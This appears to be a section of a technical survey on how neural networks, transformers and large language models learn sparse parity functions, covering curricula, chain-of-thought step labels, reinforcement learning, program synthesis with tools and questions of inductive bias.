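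x₁x₂x₃ = ⅛ + ¼(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + ½(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a single parity term into a staircase. When a three-bit parity is written in terms of the centred inputs, its leap drops from 3 to 1. For a parity of k bits, the coefficient of each single bit is the average input raised to the power k − 1, so this helps less as k grows. With an average of ½, the coefficient is ¼ for three bits but only 1/512 for ten.

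*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) trained networks with one hidden layer on a parity of 5 bits out of 128. Training failed completely on uniform inputs but reached a perfect solution on biased ones.

A network that fits biased inputs perfectly can still make errors on uniform ones. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that fully connected networks quickly reached zero training loss on strongly biased inputs but kept making errors on uniform inputs. They attribute this to the number of −1s in each input. With n = 100 and an average coordinate value of ½, a typical input has about 25 of them, give or take four or five, while a typical uniform input has about 50. The biased training data therefore include almost no inputs that resemble typical uniform ones.

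One remedy is a curriculum that starts with biased inputs and moves to uniform ones, either gradually or in sharp steps. Training on biased inputs reveals the relevant bits, and training on uniform inputs then corrects the learned function. This requires a source that can label inputs from any chosen distribution, so comparisons with ordinary training don't use equal data.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) mix two input distributions throughout training, so they don't need a schedule. The mixture correlates the relevant bits with the label, and a network provably learns the parity from it. The proof uses population gradients. The mixture depends on S, the set of relevant bits, so the inputs contain information about which bits are relevant.

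In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) isolate the effect of order by giving both learners in their theorem the same mixture of sparse and dense inputs. For some parities of many bits, a network with one hidden layer succeeds if it sees the sparse inputs first. No fully connected network trained by noisy gradient descent on the unordered mixture succeeds in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper. The theorem holds only in a particular range of settings, though their experiments show the same pattern beyond it.

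### Splitting a parity into two-bit steps

The other way to provide a partial signal is to label the steps of the calculation. For S = {3, 8, 21, 30}, a chain of running parities is

x₃, x₃x₈, x₃x₈x₂₁, x₃x₈x₂₁x₃₀.

These values are the terms of a staircase, but the learner sees each one separately instead of their sum. Each value after the first is a parity of only two inputs, the previous value and one new input bit. A tree computes the same parity in fewer rounds. It computes pairs such as x₃x₈ and x₂₁x₃₀ in parallel and then multiplies the results in pairs, so a parity of 32 bits takes five rounds instead of 31.

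Wies and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that recurrent networks can learn parities efficiently with labels on all these steps. They use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier values at each step instead of its own. They also show that without intermediate labels, gradient methods need exponentially many steps when k is large. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki later pointed out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that this negative result holds only if the errors in the gradient follow certain worst-case patterns.

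The number of labelled steps in the recurrent-network theorem grows in proportion to n. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number would give a similar advantage. The leap calculation suggests it would not, at least for a single network trained on sums of parities. Adding one intermediate term halfway along halves the largest group of new bits, but that group still grows with k.

Kim and Suzuki extend the positive result to a one-layer transformer that computes parity as a tree of pairwise products. Its attention depends only on position, and its feedforward part is built to multiply two signs by outputting 1 if their average is 1 or −1, and −1 if it is 0. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each node. With teacher forcing and on the order of n^(2 + ε) examples, for any small ε > 0, one large gradient step is enough. The gradient on the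 two correct positions is of order 1/n², and it is smaller everywhere else.

The matching lower bound for training without intermediate labels is much weaker than it first appears. It assumes that k is proportional to n, and with n^(11 + ε) examples it shows that a learner needs more than about n^(ε/4) gradient queries. For n = 64 and ε = 1, ignoring constants, that is about three queries, and the number of examples exceeds the number of distinct inputs. The proven gap between training with and without intermediate labels becomes large only when the number of examples is exponential in n.

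The experiments are stronger evidence. Kim and Suzuki trained models on 100,000 examples of 64 bits, with k = 8, 16 or 32. For k = 32, a model trained only on the final label stopped improving almost immediately. A model trained on all the steps but fed its own earlier outputs learned some of them, then became unstable and never predicted the final label. A model trained with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps, solved the problem.

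A model that generated its own steps but had a check for errors also succeeded. The check runs the model on extra unlabelled inputs. If the outputs at one level of the tree are nearly constant, that level has not yet learned anything useful, and the procedure blanks out everything after it. With this check, the model learned one level at a time.

### How many examples the steps save

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, study a chain of running parities and measure the number of examples needed rather than the number of gradient steps. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the parity from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Given the current running parity, only one input bit correlates with the next one. The feedforward weights learn this correlation first, which then causes attention to concentrate on that bit.

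The paper proves that training without a chain of thought requires a number of examples exponential in k, but only if the learner makes a fixed number of passes over the data and has less than about nk bits of memory. Real networks usually have more memory than that. The theorems also require k to lie between roughly n/log⁵ n and n/log⁴ n. With natural logarithms, the upper limit is still below 2 at n = 10,000, so the theorems don't apply to the sizes in the experiments.

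In those experiments, standard transformers saw fresh examples at every step, up to a limit of ten million. With n = 30 and k from 1 to 4, the number of examples needed without a chain grew exponentially with k. With n = 100, a one-layer transformer without a chain failed to learn within the limit from k = 4 onwards. With a chain, it succeeded at every size tested from k = 20 to k = 100, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

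Reusing data made the chain of thought less essential. Wen and colleagues trained transformers without a chain on 10,000 examples of a parity with n = 20 and k = 6. After up to 1,000 passes, almost all reached perfect accuracy on new inputs, though with a chain five passes were enough. A four-layer transformer also succeeded on 50,000 examples but failed on a million. This fits Kim and Suzuki's point that extra samples can make parity harder for gradient descent.

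When training without a chain succeeded, attention narrowed to a few positions during the plateau, before accuracy rose. In the failed run, attention stayed spread out.

Having labels for the intermediate steps may matter more than writing the steps down. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write a chain of steps computed parities of 8 to 256 bits perfectly, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Other models wrote no chain but had the running parities as extra training targets, and they solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. So the labels can teach a network to compute a parity in one pass, although a model trained to write a chain may come to depend on it.

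Lintilhac and Shaikh explain the benefit differently, by how flat a solution is. Part of their bound on test error grows as the cube of the number of bits a function multiplies together. The cube is 8 for a two-bit step and 27,000 for a 30-bit parity. For the parity of a whole string, their bound grows linearly with length if the model writes out intermediate steps and exponentially if it doesn't.

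Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the exponential one doesn't prove that a model without a chain must fail. The analysis also assumes that training finds an exact fit at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as a solution built by hand. The learned solutions that were measured met this condition easily, but all were for functions of at most five bits per term. They don't show whether gradient descent would find such a solution for a long parity, which is the question at issue.

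### Do the intermediate labels give the answer away?

An obvious objection is that the labels on the steps reveal S. The product of two consecutive values in a chain is the next relevant bit. With n = 100 and k = 10, the learner can compare these products with the 100 input columns one step at a time. After 17 examples, the chance that any wrong column still matches at any of the ten steps is below 1%. With only the final labels, the learner would need either a vast search or Gaussian elimination with about 100 examples. The same objection applies to the success of chain of thought on held-out parities in prompts.

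The objection is right that these results don't show that gradient descent can discover the steps. They show that it can use them, which is still an achievement for a method that can't learn from the final labels alone. The steps help other algorithms too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies noisy parities with chains from several sources, which can add the same bits in different orders. For large k, no known method learns quickly from the noisy final labels alone, but the chains make the problem tractable.

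Reinforcement learning might seem to avoid the problem. The model writes whatever intermediate steps it likes and receives a reward if its final answer is right, so nobody has to label the steps. But Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, prove that the old difficulty returns. Let m(x) be the model's average answer to input x, over all the chains it might write. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

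E[χ_S(x) m(x)].

Its gradient is the correlation between the parity and the derivative of m, so the signal is as weak as in ordinary training, no matter how long the chains are.

Rewards for each step remove this difficulty. Lyu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn every step in a single update. The reward for each step depends on the values the model produced just before it, so a later step gets useful feedback even when an earlier one is wrong. Without teacher forcing, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to match fixed correct answers, teaches only one level of the tree per update, because a later label is useful only once the earlier steps are right. With teacher forcing, it also teaches all levels at once. The difference therefore comes from the feedback on each step rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

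The theorem uses population gradients and a mask that lets each level attend only to the previous one. These simplifications may explain why the theorem guarantees success without teacher forcing, while a similar run by Kim and Suzuki failed. More importantly for the objection, whoever gives the rewards must know which bits each step should combine, so step rewards reveal S much as step labels do.

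### Learning from few demonstrations, or none

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can work if it already produces some correct chains. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of all 50 bits. When a quarter of the training sequences contained the full chain and the rest gave only the answer, models trained to predict the next token and made to always choose the most likely one still did no better than chance after more than ten million sequences.

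The models had learned the chain, but they wrote it only about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. The first value of a chain is x₁, and half of the short answers also equal x₁ by chance. After writing x₁, a model with p = ¼ continues the chain with probability 2p/(1 + p), or 40%, so it is more likely to stop. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping when p exceeds ⅓, which is also where Tsilivis and colleagues saw the models begin to succeed.

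Rewarding correct answers makes the model write out a chain more often. A chain always gives the right answer and a guess does so half the time, so if the model trains on its own correct answers, the odds of writing a chain double in each round. One round raises the share of chains from 25% to 40%, and six rounds would raise even a share of 1% above ⅓. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately, although training could still fail if the second stage started too early. The model learned the steps from the demonstrations, and the reward made it use them more often. Because k = n, there was no hidden set to find.

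*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer demonstrations. It shows the model most of a worked solution, rewards it for completing the rest, and hides more as the model improves. The method was tested on a chain of 16 steps. At each step, the model writes a bit of its choice, then the parity of that bit, an input bit and the previous parity. A random attempt at the whole chain is correct once in 65,536 tries on average, but a random attempt at the last step alone is correct half the time.

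With 1,024 worked examples, a billion-parameter language model learned the task in under 700 iterations. With supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the format. An earlier method that revealed parts of the solution on a fixed schedule was still imperfect after 16,000 iterations. The help can shrink to nothing by the end of training, but the method still starts from complete solutions.

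Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculate how much such a curriculum reduces the number of attempts needed. If a model can already multiply bits but chooses each next position at random, the chance that it writes the right chain for ℓ relevant bits is of order 1/n^(ℓ + 1). Rewarding only the complete chain therefore requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with its length. If the model first masters the parity of one relevant bit, then two, and so on, each stage lowers the chance of success by a factor of only about n, and the total number of attempts becomes polynomial. The rewards depend only on final answers, but the final answer at stage ℓ is the parity of the first ℓ relevant bits, so the curriculum supplies the intermediate labels one stage at a time.

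On a different task, easy examples can replace demonstrations. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer rewarded only for final answers learns to follow a path through a graph step by step, if enough of the training problems have short paths. Learning becomes infeasible as the share of these problems goes to zero.

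Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the closest equivalent for parities in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*. Their method uses no labels or rewards for intermediate steps. In phase r of the version they analyse, the first r input bits vary and the rest stay at +1, so the label is the parity of the first r bits. After each phase, the model appends its own internal vector to the input as a "thought" that it can use in the next phase. They prove that if the latest thought already contains the previous parity exactly, one gradient step can move 99% of the attention to that thought with probability at least ¼.

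They then tested the method on a hidden parity of 10 bits out of 20, using a one-layer transformer and 20 random seeds. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases. With the same curriculum but no thoughts, accuracy fell steadily as the parity grew. A model trained directly on the full problem, without a curriculum or thoughts, stayed at 50%. The experiment shows that a network can form useful intermediate values without seeing labels for them, but the method still depends on chosen inputs. When only a few bits vary, any change in the label must come from one of them, much as a teaching sequence in a prompt reveals one relevant bit at a time.

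## Can large language models infer a parity from examples?

The small sequence models that found parities in a prompt had all been trained on parity prompts first. A large language model usually has not, but its training data includes text about parity and Gaussian elimination, and a great deal of code. How much that material helps depends on whether the model must give a label at once, can reason in text first, or can write and run programs.

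### Answering at once

In 2023, Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested three pretrained models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B. The prompt asked the model to learn "the underlying boolean function" and listed labelled strings of 5, 7 or 15 bits. The model could output only a space and a label, so it could not write out any reasoning. Each sequence had 50 labelled strings when the strings were 5 or 7 bits long, and 100 when they were 15 bits long. The researchers asked for a prediction after every fifth string.

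On parities, they describe the models as better than random and comparable to the nearest-neighbour rule. That rule does well when only two bits matter, because the closest example usually has the right label. With 15 bits in total and 95 examples, it would be right about 68% of the time.

But the hidden set in this test could have any size, and then the explanation is different. For any two different strings, exactly half of the possible sets give them different labels, so the nearest example is useful only when it is identical to the new input. With 45 examples of five bits, this happens 76% of the time, because there are only 32 possible strings, and the rule's expected accuracy is 88%. The expected accuracy falls to 65% for seven bits and 50% for 15 bits.

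So a model could match the rule on short strings by looking up repeated inputs, without finding S. A learner that did find S would improve much sooner. Ten random five-bit examples determine S 97% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour rule is right only 64% of the time after ten examples.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) includes a task that amounts to a hidden parity of four bits out of eight. Eight variables have meaningless names, and the four that equal 1 form the hidden set, so there are 70 possible sets. Each example is Python code that adds four to six of these variables, sometimes with repeats, and prints the remainder after division by 2.

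GPT-3.5 essentially failed to learn the variables from up to 200 examples in a prompt, answering without written reasoning. On almost every kind of question, it did worse than a baseline that ignores the particular prompt, and going from 10 to 200 examples made little or no difference. After fine-tuning on 32,000 examples, the same model assigned the correct value of a variable a probability of 80% on average, and fine-tuned GPT-4 did better.

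Here too, fine-tuning worked where prompting did not, although it used far more data. The inputs were also easier than uniform ones, because repeated variables cancel. The label of A + B + B + C + C, for example, is simply the value of A. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6% of the examples, or roughly 1,900 of the 32,000, reduce to a single variable and give gradient descent a direct signal about individual bits.

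### Proposing programs and testing them

Singhal and colleagues ask a language model for a program instead of a label. They put 100 of 200 labelled examples in the prompt and request a concise Python function that reproduces the labels, without mentioning parity. The model writes up to five functions in separate attempts. Ordinary software then runs each function on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The model gets no feedback from this check.

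For parities, the check on held-out examples almost never accepts a wrong candidate. A wrong parity agrees with the true one on half of all inputs, so it passes 100 held-out examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The study's general theorem is much looser because it covers every kind of function. With five candidates and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the chosen program's error is within 35 percentage points of a good candidate's.

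The difficulty is getting a correct program among the five. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. If a model knew that the label was the parity of three bits out of 100 but had to guess which three, it would have 161,700 possible sets to choose from and would need about 480,000 attempts. For ten bits, it would need about 52 trillion. Five attempts can therefore succeed on a hidden set only if the model works out the set before it writes the program.

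The study tested four parities: all the bits, the first half of the bits, three random bits and ten random bits. These are the accuracies for strings of 100 bits:

| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 hidden bits | 10 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained from scratch | 49–52% | 49–51% | 50–54% | 50–51% |
| Fine-tuned language models | 50–51% | 50–51% | 51% | 50–51% |
| Labels from three open-weight models, no tools | 43–53% | 50–54% | 47–50% | 44–50% |
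| Labels from GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 82% | 66% | 47% | 47% |
| Labels from GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 99% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| Labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 48% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Programs from three open-weight models, no tools | 50%, 100%, 100% | 50–51% | 50–52% | 50–52% |
| Programs from GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Programs from GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
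| Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The label scores come from 100 test inputs each, so they have a sampling error of up to five points.

### Familiar rules and hidden sets

Two open-weight models without tools, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and OLMo-3-32B, found the parity of the whole string, but they may not have inferred it from the examples. This parity is a familiar program, so a model could guess it when shown almost any list of bit strings, and the held-out examples would confirm the guess.

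The parity of the first half takes only a few more words to describe, yet no model without tools proposed it. So a model may fail to propose a rule even when the rule is short, and with five attempts and no feedback it can't try many candidates.

A randomly chosen set of bits is not a familiar set that a model could guess by name. Without tools, every model stayed near 50% accuracy on both hidden sets. With tools, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved both perfectly. Singhal and colleagues publish a summary of the reasoning on the ten-bit task, in which the model sets up a system of linear equations modulo 2 and solves it to find the relevant bits. The idea of trying a parity rule and the method of solving for it came from pretraining, but the model found the set itself by calculation.

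The prompt contained 100 examples, which give as many equations as there are unknowns. A random system of this size has a unique solution only 29% of the time, but it has at most four solutions more than 99% of the time. The true solution has ten 1s and a wrong solution usually has about 50, so a program can pick the solution with the fewest 1s.

All five wordings of the request gave 100% accuracy on ten hidden bits. With only ten labelled examples, far too few to identify the set, accuracy was 49.3%.

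### Why programs did better than labels

GPT-5-Thinking could also use tools when it had to return labels, but it reached only 75% and 79% on the hidden sets. It had to solve the problem again for each test input, because each one required a new call. If a call either finds S or ends in a guess, then about 50% and 58% of the calls found it. The two rates are the same within sampling error, although there are about 100 million times more sets of ten bits than of three. Elimination would produce this result, because the number of steps it takes doesn't depend on k.

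At those rates, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% to 99% of the time. Repeated attempts and a reliable check could therefore explain most of the gap between labels and programs for this model. Singhal and colleagues argue instead that the form of the answer matters, because asking for a program directs the model's tool use towards finding a rule.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro support them. With tools, its labels were no better than chance on any of the four parities, but its programs were always right. Repetition can't explain that. They also ran GPT-5-Thinking with tools inside AIDE-ML, a system that searches over machine-learning pipelines and returns a trained predictor. It scored between 49% and 50% on all four parities.

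Programs are also faster to use. Proposing them took about 2.1 seconds per training example, and the chosen program then labelled a new input in 0.2 seconds, whereas GPT-5-Thinking took 54 seconds for each label it predicted directly.

### Gradient descent on the same examples

The transformers trained from scratch and the fine-tuned language models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and received the same 200 examples. Their failure on hidden sets is not surprising, because even very wide networks in the experiments by Edelman and colleagues failed in some runs when given 3,000 examples of a parity of three bits out of 100.

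Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained a 75-million-parameter transformer on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity. It fitted the training labels almost perfectly but scored 50.7% on new strings of 100 bits. It scored 53.9% on strings of 20 bits, probably by memorizing examples rather than learning the parity. There are only about a million such strings, so roughly 9% of random test strings also occur in the training data. A model that remembered those and guessed the rest would score 54.5%.

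The study also proves that when each example's gradient has b bits of precision, gradient descent needs at least on the order of √N/2ᵇ fresh examples, where N is the number of possible sets. For sets of ten bits chosen from 100, √N is about 4.2 million, but at 16 bits of precision the bound falls to about 63 examples, ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore too weak to explain why 100,000 examples were not enough.

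### Elimination in writing

Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking can reason in text before it answers. In principle this is enough, because a model that recognises the linear system could write out Gaussian elimination in easy steps and then, just as easily, check S against examples it had not used.

The problem is the amount of writing. Solving n equations in n unknowns by eliminating the unknowns one by one means writing out about n³/6 bits, because about half of the remaining equations change in each round. This is 1,330 bits for n = 20 and about 167,000 for n = 100. Even at three bits per token, the calculation for n = 100 would take about 56,000 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues limited each program-writing call to 20,000.

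Errors are another obstacle, since one wrong bit can make the answer wrong. For an even chance of finishing without an error, the model's error rate could be no higher than about one in 240,000 bits for n = 100, or one in 1,900 for n = 20. The check against unused examples would show that an error had occurred but not where.

GPT-5-Thinking's scores near 50% without tools therefore don't show that it failed to recognise the problem, or that it would fail on 20 bits. They are also weak evidence about the best reasoning models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger.

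For small problems, a model could also write out a search. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) trains a language model on worked solutions to puzzles in which a secret rule turns one 8-bit string into another. The solutions include steps that search exhaustively with backtracking, check candidates against the examples, and build a truth table. The rules can combine XOR with shifts, AND, OR and other operations, so this is not a test of parity.

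The same approach would work for a sparse parity. If two examples agree at every position in a candidate set but have different labels, that set can't contain all the relevant bits. For three bits out of eight there are 56 sets to try, and for three out of 20 there are 1,140. For ten out of 100 there are far too many to search in writing, so a model could finish only by using elimination.

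## What does the comparison show about inductive bias?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than others that fit the same examples equally well. For sparse parities, the term covers three things that are easy to confuse. The bias of random weights is that randomly chosen weights produce certain functions far more often than others. The bias of training is that gradient descent reaches some functions quickly and others hardly at all. The learned prior is what a model picks up in meta-training about which functions its prompts are likely to contain.

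A function with a short description can still be very hard to learn by gradient descent. The parity of ten bits out of 100 takes only 44 bits to specify, and a network with 11 hidden units can represent it exactly, but the gradient signal is so weak that ordinary training has almost no chance of finding it. A bias towards short descriptions would also favour x₁x₂x₃ over x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but training finds the longer function much sooner because the extra terms lower the leap from 3 to 1.

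### What random networks compute

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues measured how often flipping one input bit changed the output of untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights. For a Boolean function picked uniformly at random, a flip changes the output half the time. For a k-sparse parity of n bits, the fraction is k/n, which is 0.1 when four bits out of 40 matter and 1 when all of them do.

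With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions whose output hardly ever changed with the input. LSTMs were more sensitive, though still less so than a random function. With the starting weights people use in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, with transformers somewhat lower. The clearest contrast therefore comes from weights that people don't normally start training from. But some of the difference survived training. When both architectures memorised random binary labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits, the transformers ended with much less sensitive functions.

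If we drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit the training data, each function that fits would turn up in proportion to how often random weights produce it. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent produces roughly the same distribution of functions across a range of architectures and datasets. If so, transformers should favour low-sensitivity functions after training too.

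Their results on parities of 4 out of 40 bits fit this account. Transformers could learn the parity from as few as 2,500 examples, and with larger training sets they could do so even when 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the labels and settled on functions much more sensitive than the true one. But Bhattamishra and colleagues rightly warn that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success.

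A preference for low sensitivity can steer a network away from memorised functions, but it doesn't favour the correct four bits over any others, because all 91,390 parities of four bits out of 40 have the same sensitivity. The LSTMs also overfitted on a task other than parity. On long strings with some wrong labels, they did so even when the correct label was a copy of a single bit, which gives gradient descent a strong signal. When the strings varied in length, the two architectures performed about equally well.

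### Rare functions and unreachable functions

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed picture of random transformers with a theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They count the inputs on which no single bit flip changes the output. About 84% of inputs have this property for the majority function on 100 bits, but none do for a sparse parity, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the label.

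They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such inputs once the strings are long enough. A transformer with width D and L layers has at least n to the power (D − 1)/(2L) − 5 of them, while a random Boolean function has only one on average. The weights that compute a given sparse parity at every length therefore have zero volume, so a random draw will almost surely miss them.

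Sparse parities can still have positive volume at a fixed length. If some weights compute a function correctly by some margin on every string of 100 bits, slightly different weights do so too. The theorem may also apply only to long strings. For a two-layer transformer of width 128, its lower bound exceeds the total number of strings until n passes 205. The theorem also leaves out the small constant that practical transformers use to avoid dividing by zero when they normalise activations. Kövér and colleagues show that, with that constant, any fixed transformer that must keep a fixed margin of confidence fails on every non-constant function once the strings are long enough.

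The experiments used strings of 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, and we can use them to compare rarity and difficulty directly. The table's second column shows the number of functions of each type, and the fourth shows the strongest correlation between the label and any one bit.

| Function of 100 bits | Candidates | Average sensitivity | Strongest single-bit correlation | Learned by transformers |
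|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes (tested on the first bit) |
| Majority of all bits | 1 | about 8 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Parity of 5 bits | 75,287,520 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Parity of all bits | 1 | 100 | 0 | No |

Judged by average sensitivity, the five-bit parity should be easier to learn than the majority, but transformers learned only the majority. Judged by the number of inputs for which no single-bit flip changes the output, copying one bit should be as hard as the parities, because none of these functions has any such inputs. Yet every transformer learned to copy the bit perfectly. The correlation with single bits matches all four results. At this length, the bias of training therefore predicts success better than the bias of random weights.

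A correlation of zero doesn't make a function impossible to learn. Transformers learned parities of four bits out of 40, which have about 800 times fewer candidates than parities of five bits out of 100. Bhattamishra and colleagues also failed to get good results with five bits out of 100, so the failure in the table doesn't depend on one team's settings.

### Attention needs few parameters

The choice of architecture can reduce the number of parameters needed to represent and learn the parity of two bits. In a feedforward network with n inputs, even one hidden unit connected to all of them needs n weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, prove that attention can learn this parity with far fewer trainable parameters.

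The transformer has one layer and two attention heads. Each position has a fixed random vector, and each head has a trainable query vector. A head computes a weighted average of the bits, giving more weight to positions whose vectors resemble its query. The output is the product of the two averages, up to a fixed sign. If each head puts all its weight on a different relevant bit, this product is the parity.

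Training changes only the two query vectors, whose dimension needs to grow only as (log n)⁴, where n is the number of bits. One step along the exact population gradient then brings the error close to zero when n is large. With natural logarithms and no constants, (log n)⁴ is smaller than n only when n is above about 5,500. But in experiments with up to 512 bits and at most 100 dimensions, the dimension needed for reliable learning grew roughly as (log n)⁴.

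The saving does not extend to data. The gradient towards the relevant positions is still of order 1/n², and the theorem for finite data requires about n⁴ examples, more than in comparable results for feedforward networks. Han and Ghoshdastidar think this bound is loose, and their models needed far fewer examples in practice. Still, attention doesn't make the signal stronger than the general gradient bound allows.

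The model also has much of the answer built in, because its output is always the product of two selected bits. Training only has to choose the pair, which takes about 17 bits of information when n = 512. The proof doesn't extend to larger k. In an experiment on this restricted setting, with 30 input bits and the theorem's learning rate, almost every run with softmax attention succeeded within a few passes through the data, while linear attention took much longer and succeeded in about half of its runs. The experiment doesn't show whether linear attention trains worse or can't select a position as sharply.

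### A prior from the tasks, or a mechanism from the architecture?

According to one view, meta-training replaces a network's general bias with a prior suited to its tasks. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes training on related tasks as a form of hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which experience with earlier tasks shapes expectations about new ones. With enough training, a recurrent network can update on new examples almost as well as an ideal Bayesian learner. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that the learned procedure need not resemble the gradient descent used to train the network.

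This view would explain why a successful in-context learner could need much less data for each new parity than a network trained from scratch, which has no such prior.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue instead that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms, such as counters, and that the architecture limits which mechanisms it can build. They use meta-training to find good starting weights, from which an LSTM learns a new formal language (a set of strings that follow a rule) by gradient descent. Their method therefore tests the general idea but not learning from prompts.

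Goodale and colleagues found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, apparently because it forced the network to learn a useful mechanism. If meta-training instead gave the network a prior over languages, training on a single language should have left it badly prepared for others. Meta-training that favoured complex languages also worked about as well as meta-training that favoured simple ones. The benefit disappeared when they replaced LSTMs with GRUs, similar recurrent networks that don't develop counters in the same way. However, they kept reassigning the symbols, so even a single language gave the network many slightly different tasks.

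In the parity experiments, both the architecture and the training tasks affected what a model learned. Mamba learned two-bit parities from the same prompts on which transformers failed, and a transformer that had failed succeeded when other tasks were added to its training. Pretraining on regression also shortened the parity plateau. A reusable way of comparing examples would explain this better than a prior over parities.

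The plateau also shows that having a prior is different from being able to update it. While Kim and colleagues' transformer was stuck there, it made almost the same guess that an ideal Bayesian learner would make before seeing any examples. So its output already reflected the right prior, but it had not learned to revise its guess using the prompt.

Even when meta-training succeeds, the training tasks don't fully determine the model's prior. Abedsoltan and colleagues' chain-of-thought models handled most held-out parities, but not those that required using a position seen in training at a new step of the chain. The models' prior was therefore broader than the training set but narrower than the class of all parities, and the architecture and the format of the chain probably shaped it.

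The prior can also change during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies prompts generated by a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With an intermediate number of chains, a transformer first learned to estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt, which also works for new chains. With more training, it moved towards identifying which training chain had produced the prompt. A model trained on 45 parities could change similarly, and its accuracy on those parities would not show the change.

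### Generalising from a prompt and from weights

Other studies compare how models generalise from the same kind of information when it is given in a prompt and when it is stored in their weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used items with two features. The combinations AX and AW had one label and BW had another, so the first feature alone predicted the label. They then tested the new combination BX. A learner that follows the simplest rule gives BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole examples favours neither label, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

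Transformers that had learned the labels in their weights followed the rule. When the labelled items appeared only in the prompt, transformers trained for in-context learning split evenly between the two labels. Training on prompts that required the rule made them follow it in context as well. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from a prompt, while one with a billion parameters relied on similarity.

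The first of these findings carries over only partly to parity. In Chan and colleagues' test, a single feature predicts the label, so gradient descent has a direct signal. When no single bit correlates with the label, as in parity, networks trained on a small dataset often memorise it first and find the rule much later, if ever. Chan and colleagues' finding about training prompts carries over better. Kim and colleagues' transformer learned three-bit parities from prompts more accurately than it could have by relying on similarity to the nearest example, but only after training on a suitable mixture of tasks.

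Prompts can have a large advantage over fine-tuning for facts stated in language. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. The training text named the person first, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to perfect with the dataset in the prompt. It was close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning because the model always chose names it had seen as answers in training.

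The advantage was smaller on reversed comparisons between nonsense words, and almost absent on questions about categories for which training gave only one fact. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when other facts in the data supported them. Lampinen and colleagues then put the dataset in a prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset often did better than prompting. Like labels on the steps of a parity, the added inferences were direct training examples of conclusions that the model had not learned from the original data by gradient descent.

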